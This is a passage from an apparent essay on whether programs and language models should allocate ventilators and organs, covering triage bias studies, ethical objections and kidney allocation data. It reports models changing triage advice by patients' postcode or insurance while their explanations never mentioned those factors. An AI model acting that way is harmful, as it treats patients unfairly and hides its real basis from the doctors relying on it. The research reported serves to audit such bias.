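Gibson and colleagues found no meaningful effect of a patient's sex. Describing the second patient as an older adult tended to count against them, while describing them as having a minority background tended to count in their favour. The effect of minority background grew in all four models when the wording about race was morally charged. These tests paired a social fact with a small clinical difference, so they show what can affect a close decision, but not that the models would ignore a large medical need.

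Other researchers have looked for such effects in emergency triage, where a model rates one patient's urgency instead of choosing between two. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), a patient reports two weeks of constant headache with blurred vision and nausea, symptoms that need urgent attention in anyone. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23 per cent of runs when the patient mentioned living in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and in 73 per cent when the patient lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 63 per cent of runs for a patient with private insurance and in 100 per cent for one with none. GPT-5.4 mini varied less, between 87 and 100 per cent.

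The poorer patient got the more cautious advice. That may be sensible in the United States, where emergency rooms must treat people who cannot pay but specialists do not have to. It is harder to defend sending a richer patient with the same dangerous symptoms home to wait for an appointment. If a hospital used these recommendations to fill its last few beds, the richer patient would rank lower for no medical reason.

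A US postcode alone was enough to change Gemini's decisions. It sent 75 per cent of patients from low-income areas to the emergency room and 64 per cent of those from high-income areas. None of its 2,100 explanations in this test mentioned income, cost or location, so a doctor reading them would have seen only the symptoms. Telling the model to ignore where patients lived cut the gap from 11 percentage points to 6. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and the other two models showed no reliable effect of postcode.

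A broader audit, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested models on real cases of emergency triage for children. It added one detail at a time, such as race, language, insurance or how crowded the department was, and told the models to disregard these details. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still changed its urgency rating in 16 per cent of the comparisons, which fell to 5 per cent after fine-tuning on triage cases. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently steadier. These rates combine many kinds of detail, so they do not measure racial bias in particular.

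Human triage is not neutral either. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which emergency departments' urgency ratings differed by patients' race, sex, language and insurance. But a program is easier to test for such differences than a nurse is.

### Should a model agree with the majority?

These results prompt two different complaints, that a model's choices differ from most people's and that they change when nothing relevant has changed. The second is a fault on any view of who deserves the kidney, because nobody thinks the order in which a form lists two patients should decide which of them lives.

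The first is a fault only if the majority is right or is entitled to set the rule. There is a good argument for the models' choice in the case of the past habit. The doctor expects both patients to do equally well, so the medical reason for giving likely drinkers lower priority does not apply, and a preference for Patient A can only reward good conduct or punish bad. Persad and colleagues would use a lottery between patients with roughly equal claims. Unlike most people, the models also held patients less responsible for a danger that hardly anyone around them knew about. Nearly a third of the people surveyed also chose a draw.

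The models' other choices are harder to defend. It is hard to find a principle for preferring a patient with one child to a patient with two, especially when changing the order of the descriptions can reverse the preference. DeepSeek's strict priority for youth is at least a recognisable principle, but Persad and colleagues rejected it in that form, and no hospital or legislature had chosen it. Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the models' departure from public opinion, not endorsing it.

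Even a defensible opinion can do harm if one model applies it everywhere. Chandak and colleagues found that most models' values fell within the range they observed among doctors, so many of the models would not seem unusual as individual doctors. But a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another, which helps little if both consult the same model. Partial agreement can also mislead doctors. If a model assigns responsibility much as a doctor would, the doctor may assume that its recommendation follows from that judgement, when the model did not use it.

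A hospital convinced by the models' argument for a draw can hold one without a language model. It could write into its rule that patients with equal prospects draw lots, whatever their past habits, and have an ordinary program pick the name. When a model answers "decide randomly", somebody still has to hold the draw, and Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were bad at choosing at random.

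## Is it wrong for a machine to decide, even if it chooses well?

Most complaints about machines so far have concerned poor results, such as the British liver score's treatment of young adults. Better engineering might fix such faults, but some philosophers think it would still be wrong to let a machine choose.

To separate their objections from complaints about results, suppose that Alma, Bruno and Chloe again need a hospital's only available ventilator. Both the hospital's best doctor and a program would give it to Chloe. They also agree in every other such case that year, so the program saves the same people as the doctor and is just as fair to every group. If using the program is still wrong, the reason can't be who lives and who dies.

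### Choosing for the right reasons

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not let computers make decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatrist's office. He accepted that a computer might decide correctly, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. In his view, wisdom about human problems comes from living a human life.

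Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, developed a similar argument against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Applied to ventilators, it goes like this:

1. Whoever chooses which patient will live should choose for moral reasons, such as need or fairness.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
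3. So it is wrong to leave the choice to a machine, even one that always picks the right patient.

Purves and colleagues support the claim that reasons matter by imagining a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people from a group he hates. He attacks only legitimate targets, but most people still find his conduct wrong. The medical equivalent would be a doctor who gives Chloe the ventilator out of contempt for old people. Chloe should have had it anyway, but Alma could still complain about how the doctor chose.

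A program feels no contempt, so it is more like another of their characters, a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. They accept that a few such people will always get into an army, but think it would be much worse to recruit them as a matter of policy. The philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) makes a related argument about machines that decide whom to harm. Eggert thinks people owe it to each other to entrust moral judgements only to those who can notice what matters morally, weigh it up and care about getting it right. That is also why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge.

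Both arguments assume that a machine cannot have moral reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a machine with no feelings could have them. It would need to form beliefs and aims, use moral concepts correctly, recognise a moral consideration and act on it, and explain why it matters in an unfamiliar case. People do some of this without the relevant experience. For example, they understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody knows what its pain feels like. Critics answer that people at least know what some pain feels like, and Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness.

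Even if Semler is right, today's programs may not qualify. A language model that chooses a different patient when the same descriptions are presented in a different order is not responding reliably to reasons, because the reasons haven't changed. This failure has nothing to do with consciousness, and a later model might not have it. The objection would then depend on what machines can currently do, whereas Weizenbaum meant it to hold however capable they became.

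Lotteries raise another difficulty, because a lottery considers nothing about the patients, yet many people accept it as a fair way to choose between equal claims. Someone who distrusts machines could reply that people had moral reasons for adopting the lottery, but people also had moral reasons for adopting rules such as "most life-years gained", and a program that applies such a rule adds none of its own. Purves and colleagues make a similar distinction between landmines. They would object to a mine that could identify people and choose whom to kill, and their objection would not apply to an ordinary mine, which chooses nobody. They add that the more discriminating mine might still be better overall.

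They also do not want an absolute ban. They think a machine's lack of moral reasons counts strongly against it, but that fewer mistakes could outweigh this. When the doctor and the program choose equally well, the objection favours the doctor. If the program would save five more patients a year, a hospital that kept the doctor would have to explain to five families why the motives behind the choice mattered more than their relatives' survival.

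### Someone to answer for the death

If Bruno dies without the ventilator, his family may want to know who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by machines that learn. Their makers and users cannot fully predict what such machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Robert Sparrow used this idea against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths. The medical version has the same structure:

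1. People may hand over a life-and-death choice only if someone can fairly take the blame when it goes wrong.
2. When a machine chooses in ways that nobody could predict or control, nobody can fairly take the blame.
3. So people may not hand over the choice to such a machine.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs, more cautiously, argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that people who worry about such gaps need to establish when they occur and why they matter.

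In organ allocation, gaps in responsibility seem rarer than talk of unpredictable machines suggests, because identifiable people write and adopt the rules, such as the American network's Board and the designers of the British liver score. They can explain what they did and take criticism for it.

Responsibility is harder to trace to people when a language model decides, because people at DeepSeek may never have written a rule that a young heavy drinker should come before a healthy 70-year-old. But a hospital that let such a model assign ventilators would be reckless if it knew the model might choose badly, and negligent if it had not checked. Eggert thinks that people who trace responsibility this way can underestimate how independently some systems act. There would still be a gap in responsibility if a hospital tested a system thoroughly and the system then made an error that nobody could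 have foreseen.

The term "responsibility gap" may also cover too much. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing it with two narrower ideas: "epistemic responsibility gaps", about what people know, and "control misalignments", about who has control. Sarah Meredith's case had elements of both, since her doctors could neither explain her liver score nor override it. She needed an explanation and a way to challenge the score more than she needed someone to blame.

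Why a gap would matter depends on what the family wants. A court cannot justly punish anyone for a death that was nobody's fault. But Eggert points out that people can owe compensation without being at fault, for example because they benefited from the system. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could close a gap just by declaring themselves responsible. If a medical director promised in advance to answer for every ranking, Bruno's family could reasonably demand an explanation and perhaps money. It is less clear that the promise could make the director deserve blame for an unforeseeable error.

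Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, rejects Königs's relaxed attitude. An autonomous robot can make decisions like an adult but cannot suffer their consequences like one, and most people think that combination is worth avoiding. When a program replaces a doctor, a family could therefore lose a decision-maker who can suffer the consequences. But human decision-makers do not always face consequences either. The Seattle committee kept its members' names secret, and a careful doctor who makes an unavoidable mistake does not deserve blame.

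Eggert also calls it "fetishistic" to accept more deaths just so that someone can be held to account, because accountability matters mainly for the sake of the people it protects. Accountability still has some value of its own, so it counts in favour of the doctor when the doctor and the program would save the same patients. Purves and colleagues mention the opposite problem, a "merit gap" in which a machine does well and there is nobody to praise, though this seems to trouble people much less.

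### Dignity and the mechanisation of death

A different objection concerns what happens to the patient. Dirk Helbing, who studies computational social science in Zürich, and colleagues warn in *Triage 4.0* (2021) of "the mechanisation of death" and of technological selection that could resemble eugenics. They think that handing decisions and responsibility to machines would seriously conflict with human rights. One way to set out the argument is:

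1. Everyone has an equal worth, which nobody may measure against another person's.
2. A machine that ranks patients turns them into numbers and compares them.
3. So a machine that ranks patients violates their dignity, whichever of them it puts first.

Another objection to using a machine is that nobody at the hospital has to conclude that Bruno should go without. Staff act on the fact that his number is lower than Chloe's, and his death becomes the product of an administrative process. Lawyers in Germany and South Africa have made a similar argument against autonomous weapons, though an allocation program differs from a weapon because it selects people to save rather than to kill.

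Much of this objection applies to ranking people by any method. The Seattle committee compared candidates' wealth and church work without a computer. An article on Verfassungsblog (2020), a forum on constitutional law, argued that a state which forced doctors to maximise life expectancy would treat life as a commodity to add up. If that is right, it would be as wrong for a doctor to do the sum on paper as for a program to do it. That argument would not apply to a machine that drew lots, since every patient would count the same.

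Ranking patients does not have to imply that some lives are worth less. *Among equity and dignity*, a review of European guidelines from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, found that all of them recognised human dignity, generally in the sense of equal worth, even though they were written to help allocate scarce treatment. Considering whether a ventilator would help Alma or Chloe more does not obviously conflict with their equal worth, though calling Alma's life less valuable would.

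Patients with poor prospects may also gain from a score. The University of Konstanz's research project description *Efficiency and justice in resource scarcity?* notes that only a random algorithm seems to preserve equality, but also refers to studies in which follow-up triage based on a severity score reduced deaths even among patients considered "hopeless". If those results hold up, some patients would have reason to want a ranking even though it seems insulting to them.

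Helbing and the business ethicist Peter Seele would rather reject the dilemma. In *Death By Algorithm?*, an essay in The ASEAN Post, they write that lesser evils are still evils, and that society should change any situation that offers only unacceptable choices. Cars could drive more slowly, for instance, and governments could have prepared for a pandemic. USI's *Ethical challenges in the age of digitisation* summarises their rule as avoiding such dilemmas where possible and otherwise giving everyone an equal chance. Preventing shortages is better than managing them well, but a doctor with one ventilator and three patients can no longer prevent the shortage. Giving everyone an equal chance is still an allocation rule, and a machine could carry it out.

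The part of the objection that does concern machines is more modest. Bruno may want another human being to have considered his case before he lost. A doctor can sit with him and explain a program's ranking, but can't honestly tell him that somebody weighed his claim against Chloe's if nobody did. This is a real loss, but it is hard to call it a violation of human rights when Bruno would accept losing a lottery.

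### Mercy and exceptions

Purves and colleagues have another objection, which concerns the limits of rules. Philosophers call it uncodifiability, because it holds that nobody can write moral judgement down as a code:

1. Good moral judgement depends on details that no finite set of rules can cover.
2. A program can only follow rules.
3. So a program will sometimes refuse an exception that a good doctor would make.

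If this is right, no program could match the best doctor in every case, although this section has assumed that one could. Purves and colleagues point out that rival schools of moral philosophy accept the need for judgement. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct to have no exceptions.

Suppose Alma is dying on a ventilator and her daughter's plane lands in six hours. A kind doctor might keep the ventilator running until the daughter arrives, even if no rule covers this. The hospital could add a rule for travelling relatives, but it would then need others for a lifelong friend, an estranged son, and a daughter whose flight is late.

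Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines, since a machine that learns from cases does not need a rulebook. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built an experimental adviser of this kind, METHAD, which they describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Users answer 20 questions about a patient, and the answers feed into a network of 21 linked points, some of which stand for moral principles such as respecting the patient's wishes and avoiding harm. The program learned the strength of the 54 links from past cases with known solutions, by trying random sets of strengths, keeping the best and varying them. METHAD rates a proposed treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

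METHAD shows that a program can balance principles without a long list of instructions, and Meier and colleagues call its first results promising. But its designers left out justice, the principle most relevant to choosing between patients. They also had to keep the number of questions small enough for busy staff, even though having fewer details makes the advice more generic. A language model could read about Alma's daughter in the medical notes, but it might also respond to details that should not matter, as Gemini did when it gave different advice to patients from different postcodes.

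Scarcity also makes a rule that allows no merciful exceptions easier to defend here than in a courtroom. A judge can shorten one prisoner's sentence without lengthening another's. But if Alma keeps the ventilator for six more hours, Chloe waits six more hours and may die.

*Utilitarianism and the pandemic* proposes an algorithm for allocating ventilators in stages. It starts with patients who have the best chance of surviving and need the shortest treatment, and considers life expectancy only if there are still too few ventilators. The algorithm is meant for fast decisions with little information, and the article acknowledges that a utilitarian with time to think might choose differently. It can still make sense to follow such a rule when an exception looks justified, if tired doctors looking for exceptions would be wrong more often than right.

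People can also reject the question, which no ranking program does. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) compares algorithmic decisions with the political thought of Hannah Arendt, who valued people's ability to argue as equals and start something new. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a pandemic and asked the health minister, Jeremy Hunt, to switch off the ventilators of 4,000 fictional patients. He refused, and *Combatting Covid-19* praises him for it. In a real epidemic, refusing would not have produced another ventilator, and other patients might have died. But refusals can make a shortage harder for a government to ignore, while a program that fills Seattle's 12 places every month would do so without objecting to the limit.

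### One error everywhere

A doctor who wrongly turns a patient away affects the patients of one hospital, but a faulty program can make the same mistake wherever hospitals use it. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, examine this problem in hiring and lending. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They think this policy is foolish but wrongs nobody, because applicants have no right to a manager who pursues the company's interests sensibly. It becomes a moral problem if one program applies the same policy at most companies, since an unlucky applicant may then find no work anywhere. More than a third of America's 100 largest companies already used the same screening product when Creel and Hellman wrote. For patients, their argument would be:

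1. It wrongs people to shut them out of something important everywhere without a good reason.
2. Every system makes mistakes, and a system in use everywhere repeats its mistakes on the same people.
3. So replacing many doctors with one system can wrong patients, even if the system makes no more mistakes than the doctors did.

The same number of errors can have different effects. Suppose a thousand patients all qualify for a transplant list, and each applies to five hospitals. In the first case, the doctors at each hospital wrongly reject 20 per cent of them, and their mistakes are unrelated to those made at the other hospitals. In the second, all five hospitals use the same program, which also wrongly rejects 20 per cent.

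| | Separate doctors | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in 5,000 decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients rejected at least once | 672 | 200 |
| Patients rejected by all five hospitals | Fewer than 1 | 200 |

If five doctors each have a 1 in 5 chance of rejecting a patient and decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same patient is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. That chance rises to 1 in 5 if one program with the same rejection rate replaces them, because asking for a second opinion would give the same answer.

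Programs often make such mistakes because they have learned an accidental pattern in their training data. Creel and Hellman describe one that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Patients who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. Buying programs from different companies may not help if the companies use the same data. Medical programs based on deep learning, a method that finds its own patterns in large datasets, have relied disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

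The table exaggerates the contrast, because doctors' mistakes are somewhat related. Doctors read the same textbooks and can share the same prejudices, as London's dialysis doctors seem to have done.

A mistake in one program is also easier to find and correct than the same mistake made by hundreds of doctors. Once researchers had found the cancer anomaly in the British liver score, NHS Blood and Transplant could change the models for the whole country at once, although the correction came more than four years after the scheme began.

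The objection is stronger for organs than for ventilators. Sarah Meredith waited for years while the same score ranked her for liver after liver. A patient who needs a ventilator tonight usually has only one chance, so one doctor's mistake is as deadly as a national program's. If every hospital used the same program, it could still do a different kind of damage by consistently putting certain patients last, such as those whose creatinine levels overstate how ill they are.

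The argument about hiring is too weak for medicine in one respect, because hospitals have duties to their patients, whereas employers may owe strangers very little. Creel and Hellman accept that a single arbitrary decision can wrong someone when the stakes are high enough to create a duty to be accurate, as in criminal justice. Refusing someone a ventilator for no good reason probably wrongs that person even if it happens only once.

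One proposal is to add some chance to the decisions, so that the same people do not lose every time. An allocation program could draw lots between patients whose scores are too close to tell apart. This would do little harm if the differences in score were mostly error. Extending the draw to patients with clearly different prospects would lead to more deaths.

### Is failing to save someone different from harming them?

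Eggert's arguments concern cars and weapons that injure people, and Purves and colleagues' argument about weapons also concerns killing. Moral philosophers usually treat harming someone as worse than failing to save them, so these arguments may be weaker when applied to a program that allocates ventilators.

Eggert begins with an innocent person's right not to be killed. If a self-driving car kills that person, it seems wrong to call the death bad luck, like a lightning strike. But the car has no duties, so it is unclear who has violated the right. Bruno's case is less puzzling. Three people need the ventilator and only one can have it, so they can't all have a right to it, and Bruno's death need not violate any right of his. He does have a claim to fair treatment, though. If the program skips him because someone entered his age wrongly, the people who run the hospital have failed him, whether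 or not the program can have duties.

Another of Eggert's puzzles concerns the man on the footbridge. Pushing him may be wrong partly because of the attitude of the person pushing, who uses him as a tool. A robot has no attitudes, so this part of the wrong would disappear if a robot pushed him. But it would be absurd if people could make a forbidden killing acceptable by sending a machine to do it. Eggert suggests focusing instead on the potential victim's rights, which are the same whether a person or a robot pushes. Ordinary allocation mostly avoids this puzzle because it uses nobody as a tool.

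Taking a ventilator away from a patient is closer to harming them than withholding one is. *Ethics in humanitarian settings*, an article on kidney care in crises, notes that many people see no real moral difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it. It suggests that this may be true of individual patients but not of whole populations, and gives the example of Sudan, where war interrupted dialysis for many people who had not been close to death.

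A program could create a similar insecurity within one hospital if it recalculated everyone's expected benefit each hour and moved the ventilators accordingly. Every patient on a ventilator would have to fear losing it to the next arrival. The objections to delegating harm keep much of their force here, because the program would be choosing which patients to take off a ventilator that was keeping them alive.

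### Which machines do the objections apply to?

Eggert explicitly leaves aside automated harm and considers only cases in which an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whom to harm. The other arguments also apply more strongly to some of the three kinds of machine than to others.

| Objection | Carries out a written rule | Predicts an outcome for a rule | Judges for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
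| No moral reasons | Weak, because the rule's authors had reasons | Weak | Strong |
| Nobody to answer for the death | Weak, because the authors can answer | Moderate, when nobody could foresee the error | Strong, when careful testing missed the error |
| Dignity | Applies to most ranking, by people or machines | The same | The same |
| No mercy or exceptions | Strong | Strong, if a fixed rule uses the prediction | Weaker, because it can consider unlisted details |
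| The same error everywhere | Strong | Strong, and the error may be harder to see | Strong |

No kind of machine avoids all the objections. A written rule has authors who can explain it, but it cannot respond to a detail they forgot. A language model can, but perhaps for no reason that anyone chose or can defend. Designers who make room for mercy therefore tend to weaken accountability.

Some systems are hard to classify. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines a moral judgement as a judgement about what is right or good, so the language model in the military triage system comes close to making one when it rates how far an option reflects merit. A written formula then picks the casualty. The medic who set the targets can answer for the formula, but not necessarily for the model's rating.

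The objections about reasons and responsibility also depend on the machine's output being final. If a doctor considers the output and then decides, the doctor can still have reasons for the choice and answer for the result. A doctor who has no time to disagree with the output is much less able to do either.

### The case for the machine

A machine might also be preferable for reasons other than the number of lives it saves, such as consistency. If the program and the rule stay the same, Bruno's priority does not depend on who is on duty. The *Israeli Position Paper*, by a joint commission that included Israel's national bioethics council, recommends structured triage during Covid-19 partly because it makes decisions more consistent and transparent.

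But consistency has limited value without a good rule. Creel and Hellman point out that two people are alike only in relation to some purpose. Alma and Chloe are alike if the purpose is to help anyone who cannot breathe, but different if it is to gain the most years of life. A program's consistency protects Bruno from a doctor's mood, but if its rule is wrong, the program repeats the error everywhere it is used.

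A stronger argument for letting a machine decide is that it can avoid favouritism. If a program receives only medical facts, its choice can't depend on whether a patient is the surgeon's neighbour or has given money to the hospital. Even an honest doctor may push harder for a patient of many years than for a stranger. But favouritism can still enter at earlier stages, because doctors decide whom to put on a transplant list and can exaggerate how urgent a case is.

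The machine could also spare staff from having to make these decisions. Medical Device Network, a trade publication, argues that distress makes it hard for compassionate people to stay impartial during triage, and that AI does not have this problem. Purves and colleagues mention a related idea from military ethics, that making soldiers face moral choices they haven't been prepared for can be a form of exploitation. A junior doctor alone on a night shift could have the same complaint. Purves and colleagues conclude only that society should choose and prepare people better for such work, not that machines should take over.

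Eggert thinks some of this distress is valuable. A person who finds it easy to choose between Bruno and Chloe has probably not understood that one of them is about to lose everything. But a doctor can recognise that loss without personally making the decision, and exhaustion can make people choose worse. Hospitals can relieve the bedside doctor without a machine by giving the decision to a separate triage team or adopting a written rule. A program adds speed and does not tire, which matters most when there are many patients and little time. But staff are also least likely to check it then, and Medical Device Network warns that people tend to stop questioning an algorithm once it has proved reliable.

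## When should a program decide, and when should it hand over to a person?

Many objections to machine decisions are weaker if a person can overrule the machine, so a common answer is that a program may recommend but a person should make the final decision. American kidney allocation has tried something similar. A computer ranks the patients for each kidney, and staff at the procurement organisations have increasingly bypassed the ranking when they feared that a kidney would go unused.

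### Kidneys offered out of order

Their fear has a basis. In 2023 a record 27.9 per cent of kidneys removed for transplant went unused, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. A kidney deteriorates on ice while staff work down the ranked list of candidates. For a quarter of transplanted kidneys, they have to make offers to at least 73 candidates first. To save time, staff may skip ahead to a hospital known for accepting difficult organs, which can give the kidney to any of its patients. The candidates who were skipped lose their turn, and their hospitals may never learn that the kidney was available.

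*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of kidneys transplanted outside the waiting list's normal order rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 per cent of that year's deceased-donor kidney transplants. To find out whether poor organs explained the rise, the researchers looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in the normal order and the other out of order. Two kidneys from the same person are usually of similar quality, so if one was placed through the list, the other probably could have been too.

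| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

Skipping itself accounts for part of this gap. The kidney list gives a lot of weight to waiting time, so patients further down have usually waited less, whoever they are. The figures don't show that anyone meant to favour the well insured, but the kidneys did shift towards them.

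Among these pairs, staff also began skipping earlier in the list, typically at position 393 in 2020 and at position 28 in 2024. Only 14.8 per cent of the second kidneys in 2024 went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, though it would seem the obvious place to offer them. Yu and colleagues concede that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. One kidney of a pair can also have damage or awkward anatomy that the national records do not show.

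### Did skipping the list save kidneys?

*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that the share of kidneys used did not change appreciably between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence placement grew about sevenfold. About 41 per cent of the kidneys placed out of sequence were in the better half by the usual quality score.

However, there is evidence that staff tended to skip the list for harder cases. *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused. The average predicted risk was 22 per cent for donors whose kidneys were placed in list order, 40 per cent for those with a kidney placed out of order and 72 per cent for those whose kidneys went unused, though the groups overlapped.

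That still does not show that skipping the list worked, because the records mark a kidney as allocated out of order only if someone received it. Suppose staff skip the list for 100 kidneys and find patients for 60. The data will contain 60 successes, and the 40 failures will look like ordinary unused kidneys.

A fall in skipping offers another test of whether it saves kidneys that would otherwise be wasted. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the years before and after November 2024. The share of transplanted kidneys that had been allocated out of order fell from 20.2 to 16.8 per cent, while the share of recovered kidneys that reached a patient rose from 69.7 to 72.0 per cent. If skipping had been rescuing many kidneys, waste would probably have risen as skipping fell. But the network changed its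 quality score at the start of the second year, and the government began to press for fewer skips, both of which could have affected these figures. Among the lowest-quality kidneys, where a rescue is most plausible, staff skipped the list about 30 per cent of the time in both years. Skipping may well be useful for these kidneys and unnecessary for most others.

### The government's response

The network defended the practice as a failsafe against waste, one that federal rules had anticipated (OPTN, 2024). HRSA (2025), the agency that oversees the network, rejected this reading on 21 February. It said the exception in the rules is for a transplant hospital that has received an organ its intended patient cannot use. The exception does not let procurement staff skip the list, and even a hospital must show that the particular organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA ordered the network to audit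 vague explanations, define what counts as an offer, and propose a way for the public to see how often patients were skipped. It also noted that staff seemed to be offering organs by text message and personal phone, where nobody could check what they had done.

In July 2025 HRSA stopped all new work on composite scores like the one used for lungs until the network had made progress on skipping patients (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). The network had meanwhile proposed a formal fast route for organs at risk, but HRSA (2025) objected that nobody could audit it because the system did not record how long an organ had been on ice when staff first offered it out of order. A public dashboard launched in August showed that 15.2 per cent of all organs were allocated out of order in June 2025, compared with 19 per cent of transplants in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands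 oversight into organ transplant network*.

HRSA also ended a monthly human review of allocations, in which a committee examined them case by case and often asked procurement organisations for more information. HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* reports that these reviews had not led to meaningful action against rule-breaking, so HRSA replaced them with the dashboard and automated compliance reports.

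Hardly anyone wants to abolish the rescue route, the transplant surgeon Joel Adler said in a joint interview in March 2026. Yu (2026) agreed in that interview, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, that the route still lacked a standard threshold, a required justification and a mechanism for oversight.

### A rule for handing over

In October 2026, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital proposed such a threshold. Their paper, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, describes a program that sorts kidneys into those that should stay on the list, those that should leave it, and those that a person should decide about.

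The program first estimates the chance, *p*, that one of the first 100 patients on the match run will accept the kidney. The researchers chose 100 because about 90 per cent of the kidneys that are eventually placed have been accepted by then. Of the kidneys still unplaced after 100 patients, 58 per cent are discarded, compared with 20 per cent of all kidneys.

People must then decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Keeping a kidney on the list when nobody near the top will take it has a cost of 1. Taking a kidney off the list when somebody near the top would have accepted it has a cost of β. The expected costs are:

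cost of staying on the list = 1 − *p*

cost of leaving the list = β × *p*

The expected penalties for staying on the list and leaving it are equal when *p*, the chance of early acceptance, is 1 ÷ (1 + β). Pollack and colleagues mostly use β = 0.5, which treats a risk of waste as twice as bad as an unnecessary skip and puts the threshold at two thirds. A kidney with an even chance of early acceptance should then leave the list, because the penalty is 0.5 for staying and 0.25 for leaving. At an 80 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.2 for staying and 0.4 for leaving, so the kidney should stay.

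The program calculates a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true chance, and acts only if the whole range is on one side of the threshold.

| Interval for the chance of early acceptance | β = 0.5 (threshold 0.67) | β = 1 (threshold 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.60 | Leave the list | Defer to a person |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Defer to a person | Stay on the list |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Stay on the list | Stay on the list |

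β expresses how much the order of the list matters compared with the risk of losing an organ, so no amount of data can determine its value. Changing that value changes which kidneys leave the list and which ones a person decides about.

The interval narrows as the records include more similar kidneys. Suppose 55 out of 100 similar kidneys found a patient early. The 99 per cent interval runs from 0.423 to 0.671, which just includes two thirds, so the program defers. With 550 out of 1,000, the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.59, which excludes two thirds, so the kidney leaves the list.

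Two models make these estimates, and both use rules a person can read, such as "quality score above 90 and more than a fifth of the filters scarred". If both models give the same answer, or one gives an answer and the other abstains, the program follows that answer. If both abstain or their answers conflict, the program hands the decision to a person.

### Results on past kidneys

Pollack and colleagues tested the program on past records of 21,574 kidneys. It resolved 93.5 per cent of the cases and deferred the rest. The quality of the resolved cases varied widely.

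| How the models settled the case | Share of kidneys | Correct | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave the same answer | 79.4% | 85% | 0.11 |
| Only one gave an answer | 14.2% | 57 to 61% | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 70% | 0.20 |

Some of the low accuracy is deliberate. If the interval is 0.45 to 0.60, about half of such kidneys would have found a patient early, so taking all of them off the list is a mistake about half the time. The program does it anyway because β gives that mistake a smaller penalty than the opposite one. It is confident about the average for a group of kidneys, not about each individual kidney. But the cases that only one model settled also had a higher average penalty than the deferred ones, even with β taken into account, so the program kept some harder cases than it handed over. It would have handed over about 21 per cent if it had deferred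 every case on which the two models did not agree.

In the test, a more complex model, which the researchers call a black box, made the deferred decisions in place of a human reviewer. Its 70 per cent accuracy is not evidence of how well procurement staff would do with the same kidneys.

The benefit is also hypothetical. The program would have taken 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality off the list, and Pollack and colleagues estimate that about 3,700 discarded kidneys a year could be candidates for a faster route. But someone still has to accept a kidney after it leaves the list. The cost formula adds no penalty for taking a hard-to-place kidney off the list, even if nobody wants it afterwards. The program also doesn't choose where the kidney should go next, and that choice seems to have favoured better-off patients.

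The reported error rates also imply a lot of skipping. With β at 0.5, the program would take about 37 per cent of the test kidneys off the list, including roughly 2,400 that would have gone to a patient early. A committee that wanted less skipping than today would have to set β higher and accept a higher risk of wasting kidneys.

### When past practice is a poor guide

The records show which kidneys surgeons accepted but not which would have worked. Pollack and colleagues therefore added a third option, "deviate", for rules that reproduce a questionable habit. They had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 of the program's rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for case-by-case decisions, and considering the opposite of the other eight.

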